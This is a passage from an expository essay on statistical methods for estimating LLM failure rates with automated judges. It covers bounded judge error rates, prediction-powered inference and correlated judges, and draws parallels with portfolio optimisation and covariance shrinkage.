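The theorem does not cover biased estimates, so an assumption about the judge could in principle save more labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model fails while restricting the judge's true and false positive rates to chosen ranges. The true positive rate is the share of failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags.

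They prove that if researchers fix these rates at wrong values, the variance of the estimate still shrinks as data accumulate, but a bias remains. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts, and the judge flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the acceptable answers. The judge then flags 12.5% of all answers. Researchers who believe the false positive rate is 3% will estimate a failure rate of 12.3%, even with a very large number of judge scores.

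This error of 2.3 points may still be worth accepting. With 50 human labels, prediction-powered inference has a typical error of 3.1 points, so the wrong assumption gives a better estimate. With about 90 labels, the two methods are equally accurate, and the assumption has only replaced sampling error with bias. With more labels, the assumption makes the estimate worse.

In practice, Shen and colleagues set the ranges from the human labels, using intervals that have a 75% probability of containing each rate. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate, so the method adapts to the data much as James-Stein shrinkage does, without adding outside information about the judge. On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it lowered the expected squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as collecting 10% more human labels. A version that also groups answers by the judge's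 confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, equivalent to some 40% more labels. Both gains were largest when there were few labels. The proofs cover only fixed error rates, so the evidence for using ranges estimated from the data comes from these experiments.

### Where the parallel breaks

Unlike investors, who cannot produce new market history, AI researchers can write more test questions. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the overstatement in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. Going from 500 tasks to 2,000 is expensive but possible, while an investor with 30 years of returns would have to wait another 90 for the same improvement. Researchers can also remove the selection bias by testing the winner on new questions from the same population.

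Choosing a model is also less risky than optimising a portfolio, because a benchmark score is a plain average with no matrix inverse. Someone who picks the top scorer among 20 equally good models overestimates its accuracy but loses nothing by the choice. An investor who mistakenly thinks one of two equally good stocks is better can lose heavily by betting on the difference.

The matrix inverse also appears when researchers combine several judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6, just as adding correlated stocks cannot diversify away their common risk.

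In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) choose how much to use each judge by inverting an estimated covariance matrix of the scores. Their upper bound on the resulting loss of accuracy is proportional to the error in that matrix divided by its smallest eigenvalue, so near-duplicate judges cause the same difficulty as near-duplicate stocks. Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage estimator worked best in their experiments. A mistake in the matrix does less harm here than in a portfolio because, if the matrix comes from separate data, the estimate stays unbiased and only loses precision.

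A judge can also supply information that the test set lacks. It was trained on a vast amount of text, so the data-processing argument does not imply that it is limited to the information in the human labels. In this respect it is like a pretrained generator rather than one trained only on an investor's own returns.

Human labels can quickly show whether a judge's outside knowledge helps. If a judge agrees with experts 90% of the time, 200 labels measure that agreement with a standard error of 2.1 points. Checking a generator's mean return for a stock with 20% annual volatility would take much longer, because reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 100 years of new returns. Investors can check the generator's volatilities with one year of daily returns.
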